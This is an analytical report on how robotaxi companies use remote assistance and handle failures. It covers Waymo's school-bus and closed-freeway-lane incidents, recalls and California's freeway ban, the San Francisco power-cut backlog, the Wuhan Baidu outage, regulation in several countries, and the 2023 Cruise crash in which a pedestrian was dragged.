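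Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a violation. It would help to know how many of the later incidents followed a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo should look first at its questions and training if nearly all of them did, but the software still needs work if hardly any did.

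### Could the car have rejected the answer?

All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. Whether a car can reject dangerous advice depends a good deal on what it has to check.

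A car can check for a collision using its own sensors. In January 2024, a Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco moved into the intersection before the light changed. Its sensors detected a moped crossing its path, and it braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Press reports blamed a remote worker for clearing the car to go. Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), confirms that the car moved on red. It doesn't mention a remote worker, but parts of it are redacted.

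If the press reports are right, the car followed an instruction to break the law and then correctly avoided hitting anyone. Waymo similarly argues in its recall report that its cars' sensors remained fully able to detect people while the cars passed the school buses. But the law makes drivers stop partly because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them. A car that waits until it detects the child may have a second or less to stop.

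The car in Austin could have checked the agent's answer in other ways. It had already stopped to ask about the signals, and the stop arms were still out when it passed, so it could have kept looking for them after the agent replied and stopped again. It could also have asked another agent, or compared its position with the school district's bus data. Koopman suggests using such data to keep robotaxis away from buses, and the same data could prompt a car to recheck a "No".

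A calculation shows how much weight a single answer deserves. Suppose the car's own images make it 90 percent confident that the signals are active, and that agents answer this question wrongly 2 percent of the time. Both figures are invented. Before the answer, the odds that the signals are active are 9 to 1. A "No" multiplies those odds by 0.02 ÷ 0.98:

**9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.98 = 0.18, or a probability of about 16 percent**

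Even after a reliable agent says "No", there is roughly a one in six chance that children are getting on or off. A second, independent "No" would lower that chance to about 0.4 percent. If both agents looked at the same blurred picture, their answers would not be independent, so the second should get a different view or a longer clip.

Waiting would have done little harm, because the car was empty and the bus would have pulled in its stop arms anyway. A sensible rule would accept a single "Yes, the signals are active" but require stronger evidence before accepting a "No". Waymo hasn't said whether its software treats the two answers differently.

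### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in already congested streets. Eventually Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to park.

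At a conference held by the state's utilities commission in January, Waymo said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). More details emerged at a city hearing in March. At least three Waymos had hindered the emergency services, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

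*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer. Only 829 robotaxis drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, so the summary's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis can't be the number of cars. The stoppages average almost two per car, or about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some may have happened elsewhere.

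Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. That is about 4 percent of the long stops, so most of the cars presumably started moving again without a worker on the spot. Firefighters and police handled two of the retrieved cars, which they should not have had to do. Waymo accepted at the hearing that cities rely on first responders too much for this work.

### How a queue grows

A system that normally answers in seconds can leave cars standing for minutes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that 70 agents, the number Waymo later said it had on duty worldwide, each take 20 seconds to answer a request. Together they give 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5 answers a second. Suppose also that 800 cars are in the area without power, and that each drives for 60 seconds after an answer before it has to ask again at the next dark signal. Apart from the number of agents, these figures are assumptions.

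With 3.5 answers a second, the agents need 800 ÷ 3.5 = 229 seconds to answer every car once. Each car spends 60 of those seconds driving and the rest waiting:

**wait = cars ÷ answers per second − driving time between questions**

**800 ÷ 3.5 − 60 = 169 seconds**

This wait includes the 20 seconds an agent spends on the request. A car will wait that long every time it asks for help, so at any moment about 590 of the 800 cars will be standing still, even though nothing has gone wrong in any of them. With fewer than 280 cars, hardly any queue would form, as long as the requests arrived evenly.

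| Change to the example | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|
| None | 169 seconds |
| Twice as many agents | 54 seconds |
| Each answer takes 10 seconds instead of 20 | 54 seconds |
| Cars drive for 3 minutes between questions instead of 1 | 49 seconds |
| Only 200 of the 800 cars need to ask | 20 seconds |

The real overload must have been much milder or much briefer than the one in the example, where every wait is longer than two minutes and the fleet would reach 1,600 such stops in under eight minutes. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, many dark signals prompted no question, and some agents were probably helping cars in other cities. The example is more useful for comparing remedies than for working out what happened that evening.

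Waymo chose to reduce the number of help requests from its cars. One of its managers said at the hearing that the company can now notify its fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars reaching a traffic light that has lost power don't need to contact an agent. This should work well, because hundreds of cars were sending similar requests that one answer could resolve.

The new software also removes a safety check, the confirmations from agents that Waymo says it introduced out of caution when its service was new. If agents almost always told the cars to go, the check took a lot of time for little benefit. If they regularly stopped a car from pulling out in front of somebody, the software will now have to catch those errors itself. Waymo must know how often agents held a car back at a dark signal, but the figure of 7,000 successful crossings doesn't show this.

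Waymo told the hearing that it had also begun to sort problems by urgency. Sorting doesn't shorten the average wait, but a three-minute wait does far less harm when the car is in an empty side street than when it is blocking a fire engine. The surge also slowed the hotline that first responders use to report such obstructions, and one response took almost an hour.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an early commentary on the power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor management of the queue may have made delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would have. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front is waiting for an answer, answering the cars behind it first will not get them moving, so the system needs to identify which car is blocking the rest.

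Koopman took a similar view in Fortune (2025), calling the stoppages an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith also raised the possibility that the agents did answer but the cars refused their suggestions. Waymo's account of a backlog makes that less likely as the main cause. But making cars quicker to reject advice, to prevent another incident like the one in Austin, could lengthen the next backlog because the cars would need more advice.

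Overload is especially hard to plan for in emergencies because the event that causes the requests can also obstruct the help. The power cut affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and gridlock would have slowed any worker on the way to a stranded car. An earthquake could cause the same problems on a larger scale, while people were trying to leave the city. A company that staffs for an average day's requests will have too few people in an emergency.

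### Wuhan, and when stopping is the danger

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes one passenger whose car stopped after turning a corner. A screen showed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone.

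Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. They blamed a "system malfunction" but didn't say which system had failed or why it affected so many cars at once.

According to the passenger, the SOS call went through, so that car, at least, had not lost all contact with the company. The staff could talk to the passenger but apparently couldn't get the car moving. Remote assistance works only if the car can still drive itself once it has the missing information. If its driving software has failed, an agent's advice can't help, and a remote driver could help only if the controls worked without that software.

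A car that loses its connection may still drive well until it meets a situation it needs help with. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often built to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact a remote agent in time. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can get off the road without the advice it was waiting for. That assumption matters in Brettin and colleagues' example of a connection lost in roadworks, although finding a gap at the kerb is often easier than finding a way through the cones.

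Stopping reduces some risks, because a stationary car can't run into a pedestrian and its software has time to recover. Tandon and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to the stopped car. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars stopped because of severe weather and partly blocked the road, in one place near a ramp. Stopping may have protected the cars from the storm, but it also made it harder for human drivers to see ahead.

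A stop is more dangerous the longer it lasts and the more vehicles approach from behind. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 1,000 vehicles an hour use a lane of a ring road, and that one driver in 10,000 fails to notice a stationary car in time. During a five-minute stop, 83 vehicles arrive, and the chance of a crash is about 0.8 percent. During a half-hour stop, 500 arrive, and the chance rises to about 5 percent. On a side street where ten cars arrive in that half hour, the chance would be about 0.1 percent.

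So it matters a great deal whether help arrives in the five minutes shown on the screen or in thirty. It can be safer for a car with a minor fault to drive slowly to the shoulder than to stop at once in a middle lane. A car with a serious fault may not be able to do this, which is a reason to give it a simple backup system that can at least reach the edge of the road when the main software fails.

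Smith has argued for years that SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. Without one, a company can count almost any stop as safe. He adds that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for advice, where a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as conditional automation (Level 3) rather than driverless operation (Level 4). That classification would embarrass a company that advertises driverless taxis. It would also create a practical problem, because conditional automation requires somebody who is ready to take over, and a remote agent with a long queue of requests is not.

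The danger is also greater when many cars stop at once. When one human-driven car breaks down, other drivers can usually go around it. But cars in the same fleet run much the same software, and may rely on the same servers and agents, so they can all stop within minutes of each other. The 100 cars in Wuhan all needed rescuing at about the same time. A company that normally sends a worker to one or two stranded cars an hour would need many hours to reach them all.

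### What the rules cover

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that the power cut shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. Some governments already regulate it, but their rules cover different parts of the problem.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving covers both dangerous instructions and lost connections. It requires a driverless car to check any manoeuvre that its remote supervisor specifies and to refuse it if it would endanger people. If the car refuses a manoeuvre or loses its connection, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights.

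This would probably not have prevented the Austin error. The agent answered a question of fact rather than ordering a manoeuvre that the car could recognise as dangerous, and no child was in the car's path. A rule aimed at such errors would have to require the car to seek more evidence when an agent's answer contradicts what its cameras show, or require the company to measure and report how often its agents are wrong.

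China's rules come closer to addressing overload. National guidelines from 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff, with at least one person for every three cars. At that ratio, the 800 cars in the queue example would have about 267 agents, who together could give over 13 answers a second, so no queue would form. In February 2026, Waymo had about one agent for every 43 cars.

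A fixed ratio of remote operators to cars is an expensive way to prevent queues, because most of the operators would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Regulators could instead set a maximum waiting time and require companies to show, in a simulated power cut, that they can meet it. A company could then choose between hiring more operators and building cars that need help less often. Neither approach would have kept the cars in Wuhan moving, although a larger staff might have reached frightened passengers sooner.

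A California law, AB 1777, requires companies to staff a dedicated telephone line for first responders and to fit each driverless car with equipment that lets them speak to a remote worker. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. These duties took effect in July 2026, after the San Francisco power cut.

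California's two-minute rule would have been hard to satisfy that evening. According to Wang, a fire department official told the hearing that a Waymo had encroached on a fire scene inside an area the cars were supposed to avoid, and that a firefighter had to deal with it in person. A company can send an instruction to leave in seconds, but a car waiting in a long queue for permission to cross the next junction can't obey it. The rule therefore works only if the company has also solved the overload problem or lets cars leave an emergency scene without the usual confirmation.

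The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives licensed operators general responsibility for detecting problems, as well as responding to them, during journeys with no responsible person in the car. The other rules largely leave out this duty to detect problems. An operator that only waits for requests from the car would have trouble meeting it when the car fails without sending an alert. The Act's effect will depend on the detailed regulations, because the Act itself doesn't set a staffing ratio or a maximum response time.

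Markey's office reported in 2026 that it had found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Companies set their own staffing levels, agent qualifications and limits on delay. The office wants remote operations to meet clear safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of agents to cars or say when it would have more capacity. To judge whether any benchmark was strict enough, a regulator would need at least that information, along with how often agents step in, the share of their answers that are wrong and the longest waits.

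## Who notices when the car takes a wrong route or enters a closed road?

Remote agents mostly learn of a problem when a car sends a request for help, and a car on the wrong road often sends none because its software hasn't detected a problem. A passenger may notice an unexpected turn, but may not be able to tell at first whether it is a lawful detour, a fault that will send the car in circles or the start of a drive into a closed road.

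### Detour, loop or closed road?

A driverless car takes a *lawful detour* when the quickest road lies outside its operating domain. Since Waymo took its passenger service off freeways in November 2026, its cars have had to reach San Francisco's airport by ordinary streets. Philip Koopman told the New York Times that this is possible "but it's not a lot of fun", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). A passenger who knows the freeway may think the car is lost, but the route doesn't need correcting. The company could prevent most of the worry by showing the longer journey time before the passenger books and explaining the detour on the screen.

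In a *planning loop*, the car drives correctly from one moment to the next but gets no closer to its destination. In January 2025, passenger Mike Johns described how his Waymo had kept circling a car park in Arizona while he was trying to get to the airport. He noticed the error himself and spoke to a support agent by phone from the car. The car then left the loop and took him to the airport. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes and said it had since fixed the fault with a software update. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agent or the software ended the loop.

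The estimated arrival time helps passengers tell a loop from a detour. On a detour, the time left is longer than the passenger expected but falls as the car drives, while in a loop it is about the same after every lap. Software could make a similar check and raise an alarm when a car has passed the same point in the same direction, say, three times. It would have to allow for cars circling the block because there is nowhere to stop.

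Neither check reveals that a car has entered a closed road, because the car still makes good progress, perhaps better than usual in an empty lane, and the arrival time stays on schedule. Somebody has to see the cones, signs or workers and realise that the car is not responding to them.

### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, pointed out that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can differ on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

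NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended on 2 July, gives the fullest account of how Waymo cars entered closed roads that April. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. Five more made the same kind of mistake on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures, so in principle Waymo could have put them on the cars' maps. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures.

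On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade's ride was probably one of them. The committee met the next day and again restricted freeway driving.

Waymo gave two causes, which may have occurred separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a silent failure, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, the car may have detected the cones but treated something else, such as a lorry merging beside it, as the greater danger.

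Driving between two cones to avoid a lorry could be the right decision for a second or two, but a human driver would then brake and look for a way back. The Waymos could carry on at speed, which suggests that the software didn't treat being in a closed lane as an emergency in itself. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted by WFTV, says that an automated car can identify everything on the roadway but often "can't understand context". A car can fit between two cones, so recognising a row of them as a barrier requires understanding what the row means.

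### The repair and the return

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The company owns every car and updated them all between 16 and 29 June by sending them new software, so none had to go to a garage.

The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. A car that detected it might be in such a zone would slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures sooner and to let remote agents do more to help a car that had entered one.

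Waymo's cars returned to freeways in stages. Waymo dates the first return to 25 June, while the cars were still receiving the update. The return became widely known about a month later, when Holt (2026) reported it in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the Bay Area cars were due back within days of 30 July.

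The incursions started again in the autumn. Waymo's next recall report, filed on 19 November, covers eight cars between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, after the first eight, Waymo made a change meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filing, says this restricted where the cars could drive, and that Waymo imposed further limits on 10 and 11 November.

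| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Paused freeway driving, then updated the software in 3,871 cars |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Limited the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Added more limits and stopped freeway rides |

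There were 13 incursions in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The June repair may still have helped, because Waymo expanded its freeway service to Austin in September and had more cars by the autumn, so the rate per mile may have fallen. To judge the repair, we would need to know how many closures the cars encountered in each period and how many they entered. But the totals make it hard to accept Waymo's description of the episodes, which *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes, as "largely isolated incidents".

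The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, evidently didn't accept it. On 11 November it changed Waymo's permit to bar the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited an incident on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another the next day, when a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV noted that both happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, CBS News reports.

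Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets on the day of the order, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The public learned of both decisions only on 17 November. To lift the ban, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't set a timetable.

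### Who detected the incursions?

Waymo doesn't say in the June report who first noticed the problem with any of the 13 cars, or whether a remote agent tried to intervene. If Waymo's remedies gave its agents more ability to help a car in a construction zone, the agents presumably had too little before these events. That fits the narrow limits on what they can do to a moving car.

Slade's ride is the best documented of the spring incidents. The passengers and the police both noticed the error, but nobody has shown that a remote agent influenced the driving.

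We know more about how quickly the company reacted. The committee met the day after the events of 19 April and 18 May, so somebody at Waymo had learned of them within hours, whether from the cars' logs, calls to support or videos online. The single incursion of 11 April is more troubling. The report mentions no review of it until 20 April, by which time five more cars had driven into closed zones in the same city. A company that treats one car in a construction zone as a warning about every other car, rather than a freak event, will avoid some later incidents, though it will sometimes close a road to its fleet unnecessarily.

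A car's own records may not show the error, because software that mistook a closed lane for an open one will record an uneventful trip. Waymo could compare each car's position with the road authorities' lists of closures. This would catch cars that enter planned closures, like those in Phoenix, but not cars that enter a lane just coned off after a crash. For those, Waymo could look for signs such as a car alone in a lane while the traffic beside it moves slowly. Some of these alarms would be false, but an agent could dismiss each one after a glance at the video.

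### How police officers stop a driverless car

The attempt to pass the police on Interstate 280 ended differently from Slade's ride because the officers were already in front of the car. They were running a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars hold back traffic so that somebody can clear a hazard, in this case debris, from the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. An officer steered a cruiser into its path, and the Waymo fell back into line.

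In this case, at least, it is clear who noticed the error and what ended it, but less clear what Waymo's staff knew. The highway patrol said it had not communicated with the company about the incident, and Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that nobody could say whether the car had a passenger. A remote agent may still have been in contact with the car, which the officers would have had no way of knowing.

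The June repair might not have helped, even if it worked as Waymo intended. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break has no cones or workers, only patrol cars moving slowly or stopped across the lanes, so the software may never have applied the improvement.

Blocking the car worked because automated cars are especially good at stopping for solid objects. But it puts an officer in the path of a vehicle that has just misjudged the situation, and the officer must first get ahead of the car, which a patrol car chasing a Waymo at 70 mph can't do safely.

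Hand signals are less dangerous for the officer's car but harder for the software to handle. In May 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the view ahead cleared, the Waymo set off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, Tiền Phong reports. The car had read the signal correctly but, unlike a human driver, did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight.

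Waymo filed a second recall over this fault on 19 November. It had finished updating the software on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. According to Waymo, this was the only collision the fault had caused. Officers can't tell by looking at a car whether it has understood them, so an officer who had seen a Waymo stop would have had good reason to turn to the other traffic.

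Officers and firefighters can also contact the company. California's current rules, which the DMV approved in April 2026, give a company 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency officials, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also give it two minutes to direct its cars away from an emergency. The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars do not comply, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

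These time limits work better for keeping cars away from a house fire than for stopping a car on a freeway. At 65 mph, a car travels about 870 metres in the 30 seconds the company has to answer the call, and another 3.5 kilometres in the two minutes it has to send the instruction. A call made when the car passes the first cone will probably come too late to stop that car, but it could keep the next one out. This matters because Waymos have often entered closed lanes in groups: five in one day in April, seven in May, and three on each of two days in November.

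As an invented example, suppose that 12 Waymos reach a closed road during a night, one every half hour, and that each has a one in four chance of entering it.

- If nobody tells the fleet, the expected number of entries is 12 × 0.25 = 3.
- If somebody reports the first entry and the company blocks that stretch within half an hour, there can be at most one entry. The chance of that one is 1 − 0.75^12, or about 97 percent.

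The report does not help the first car, but it prevents two of the three expected entries. It would prevent more if the cars' errors were correlated. Cars with the same software that approach the same cones from the same direction may well all make the same mistake, and then the report would prevent 11 entries out of 12.

Road workers are often best placed to make this report, because they see the car arrive and are in the most danger from it. California's rules give these powers to emergency officials, so a road crew would apparently have to go through the police. A phone number on a sticker won't help a worker who has just jumped out of the car's way, so it would be more practical to give the number to the crew's supervisor before work starts, or to have the road authority send each closure to the robotaxi companies as workers set out the cones.

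Police can now also cite the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Although a citation comes too late to correct the trip, it leaves a record outside the company's control, which matters when most of the evidence about an incident is in the company's own logs.

When a stationary car is in the way, somebody may have to get behind the wheel and move it, as first responders did after the shooting in Austin. This takes them away from the emergency, and it won't be possible in a car without a steering wheel. Officers on Interstate 280 stopped a moving car with the vehicles they had, but moving a stopped car depends on what the manufacturer has built into it.

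### A flooded road

In the construction zones, some of the cars failed to recognise that the road was closed. In another case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

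The software had detected the hazard but responded too weakly, and nobody was aboard to object, so the decision was entirely up to the software. Some compromise of this kind is hard to avoid, because a car that stopped for all standing water would block roads whenever it rained, and the surface gives little indication of the depth. But a car that has detected water it may not be able to cross could stop short of it and ask a remote agent, who might see a half-submerged kerb or other drivers turning back.

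On the same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 cars. The restrictions were a stopgap while Waymo developed a final remedy, and depended on predicting where the water would be. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. Some of those streets may have been slower ones that the restrictions didn't cover.

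### Correcting every car at once

A driver who corrects an automated car fixes one error on one trip. The same car and thousands of others may make the same error at the same place the next day. A software recall changes how all of them drive. In June, Waymo updated 3,871 cars in less than two weeks, faster than any campaign could retrain human drivers. That recall was Waymo's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and two more followed in November.

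But a fast update doesn't make the diagnosis any more likely to be right. A mistake in the new software also reaches every car, as Waymo found when a single release made its cars misjudge stopped school buses. And if a fix works for most closures but not all, every car in the fleet can still get the others wrong.

Several parts of the June repair depended on the car detecting that it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down in a possible zone is a sensible safeguard because it works even when the detection is uncertain, but it doesn't help if the software misses the zone entirely. According to Tiền Phong, the autumn incursions involved lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The software therefore had to recognise closures that look quite different. If it can recognise one arrangement of cones, it may still miss a lane blocked by a patrol car.

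A quiet period is also weak evidence that a repair has worked. In the spring, the incursions fell on only three days out of 38. If such days came at random at that rate and Waymo had repaired nothing, the chance of two weeks without one would be e^(−14 × 3/38), or about 33 percent, and the chance of a month without one would be about 9 percent. A company that reopens the freeways gradually, with fewer cars at first, will see even more quiet weeks because its cars meet fewer closures.

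Counting closures would be more informative than counting days. To be 95 percent confident that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, the DMV would need to see them pass about 3,000 closures without entering one. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of that happening would be about e^(−3), or 5 percent. If the cars did enter one, the DMV would need a larger sample. The sample would also have to include night work, ramps, traffic breaks and lanes closed minutes earlier, because 3,000 passes of the same well-marked roadworks would show very little about how the cars handle other closures.

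Simulation can test a car on thousands of closures cheaply, but its designers have to think of the arrangements that will confuse the car. Waymo can also test on real roads, where the car meets arrangements the designers haven't thought of and a person at the wheel can intervene when it makes a mistake. But as with any safety driver, the tester will often brake before anyone knows whether the car would have stopped by itself.

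The surest correction is to narrow the operating domain, since a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. Waymo has done this each time as a temporary measure, which has made journeys longer and lost it some trips. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing the freeways may also raise the price of a ride compared with Uber or Lyft. The company therefore has a strong incentive to finish the repair, but also to decide too early that the problem is fixed.

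By 30 November, Waymo had restricted all 4,488 cars in the new recall but was still working on a final remedy. Its freeway rides remained suspended, though it continued to test on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat.

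## What happens in the minutes after a crash?

Remote agents' work on a crash begins after the impact. They may be able to keep a second car out of a closed road after learning that the first has entered it, but they rarely have time to prevent a collision. In the San Francisco crash described below, a pedestrian landed in a driverless car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. At Waymo's usual delays, sending a picture to an American agent and an instruction back would take 0.3 seconds, leaving the agent less than half a second to see her, understand what was happening and act.

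### From the impact to the tow truck

The first steps after an impact are automatic, and people take over from there.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Sense the impact | The car |
| Judge what the car hit, where and how badly | The car |
| Stop or pull over | The car |
| Alert remote staff | The car |
| Look at the scene, speak to passengers and police | Remote staff |
| Call the emergency services | Remote staff |
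| Move or tow the car and document the scene | Remote staff, with workers or police on the spot |

The most detailed public description of the early steps comes from a filing by Cruise (2024), a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM) that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The filing contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. A Cruise car's software registered a collision when its sensor readings crossed a threshold. It then estimated how serious the collision was, partly from what the car had hit and on which side. It classed anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. Depending on the estimate, the car made an emergency stop or tried to pull over.

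In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says it designs collision alerts to reach its operators in about 100 milliseconds. An operator must then look at the video and work out what has happened. Waymo designs the car to pull over after a collision without waiting for a human's confirmation.

Waymo's specialised Event Response Team then takes over. Its members are the company's most experienced agents, and all of them work in the United States. They talk to the passengers and the police, arrange towing, and collect photographs, police reports and sensor logs for the company's reports to regulators. Motional may send staff to a car that can't continue even with remote help, and Aurora requires a safety analysis of any crash that happens during a remote assistance session.

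### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the Cruise car's path, and later left the scene. Exponent used the Cruise car's cameras and logs to reconstruct what followed.

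| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the Cruise car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph | Kept driving at about 18 mph, predicting that neither would enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | Kept driving |
| −0.25 | She lay in front of the car | Detected something in the way, began to brake and steered right |
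| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph | Registered a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second | Set off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Her body resisted the car's movement | Recorded a traction control event |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel had turned a different amount from the others | Entered a fault state and began an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet | Stayed stopped |

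Exponent believes a human driver would probably have hit her too, because drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also says the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That seems inconsistent with its own calculation that the car would have avoided her by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before contact. The car had about two seconds between the Nissan's collision and that deadline. The paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman could meet, but its software checked only whether either would cross the car's own path, not where a collision between them might throw her.

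The dragging is easier to judge. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The car drove on because its software had misidentified where it had hit her. She was lying in front of it, mostly hidden from the laser sensors (lidar) it used to locate objects. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it pulled over because it had registered a side impact.

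The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if it had identified the impact correctly or if its map had been accurate.

The car also stopped for the wrong reason. Its software treated a mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. According to the investigation, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since Cruise had programmed its cars to search for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

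Cruise paid Exponent for this analysis, and Stanford CIS (2024), a law school research centre, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its report is heavily redacted. Readers therefore have reason to be cautious about the claim that a human driver would also have hit her, but less reason to doubt the account of the dragging, because it damages Cruise.

### What the remote staff saw

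Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona received a recording within seconds of a collision. A colleague interviewed some of them about a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one had seen a pedestrian thrown onto the car and said that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the car already pulling over.

Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff in December. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply. The investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw that evening (Fortune, 2024).

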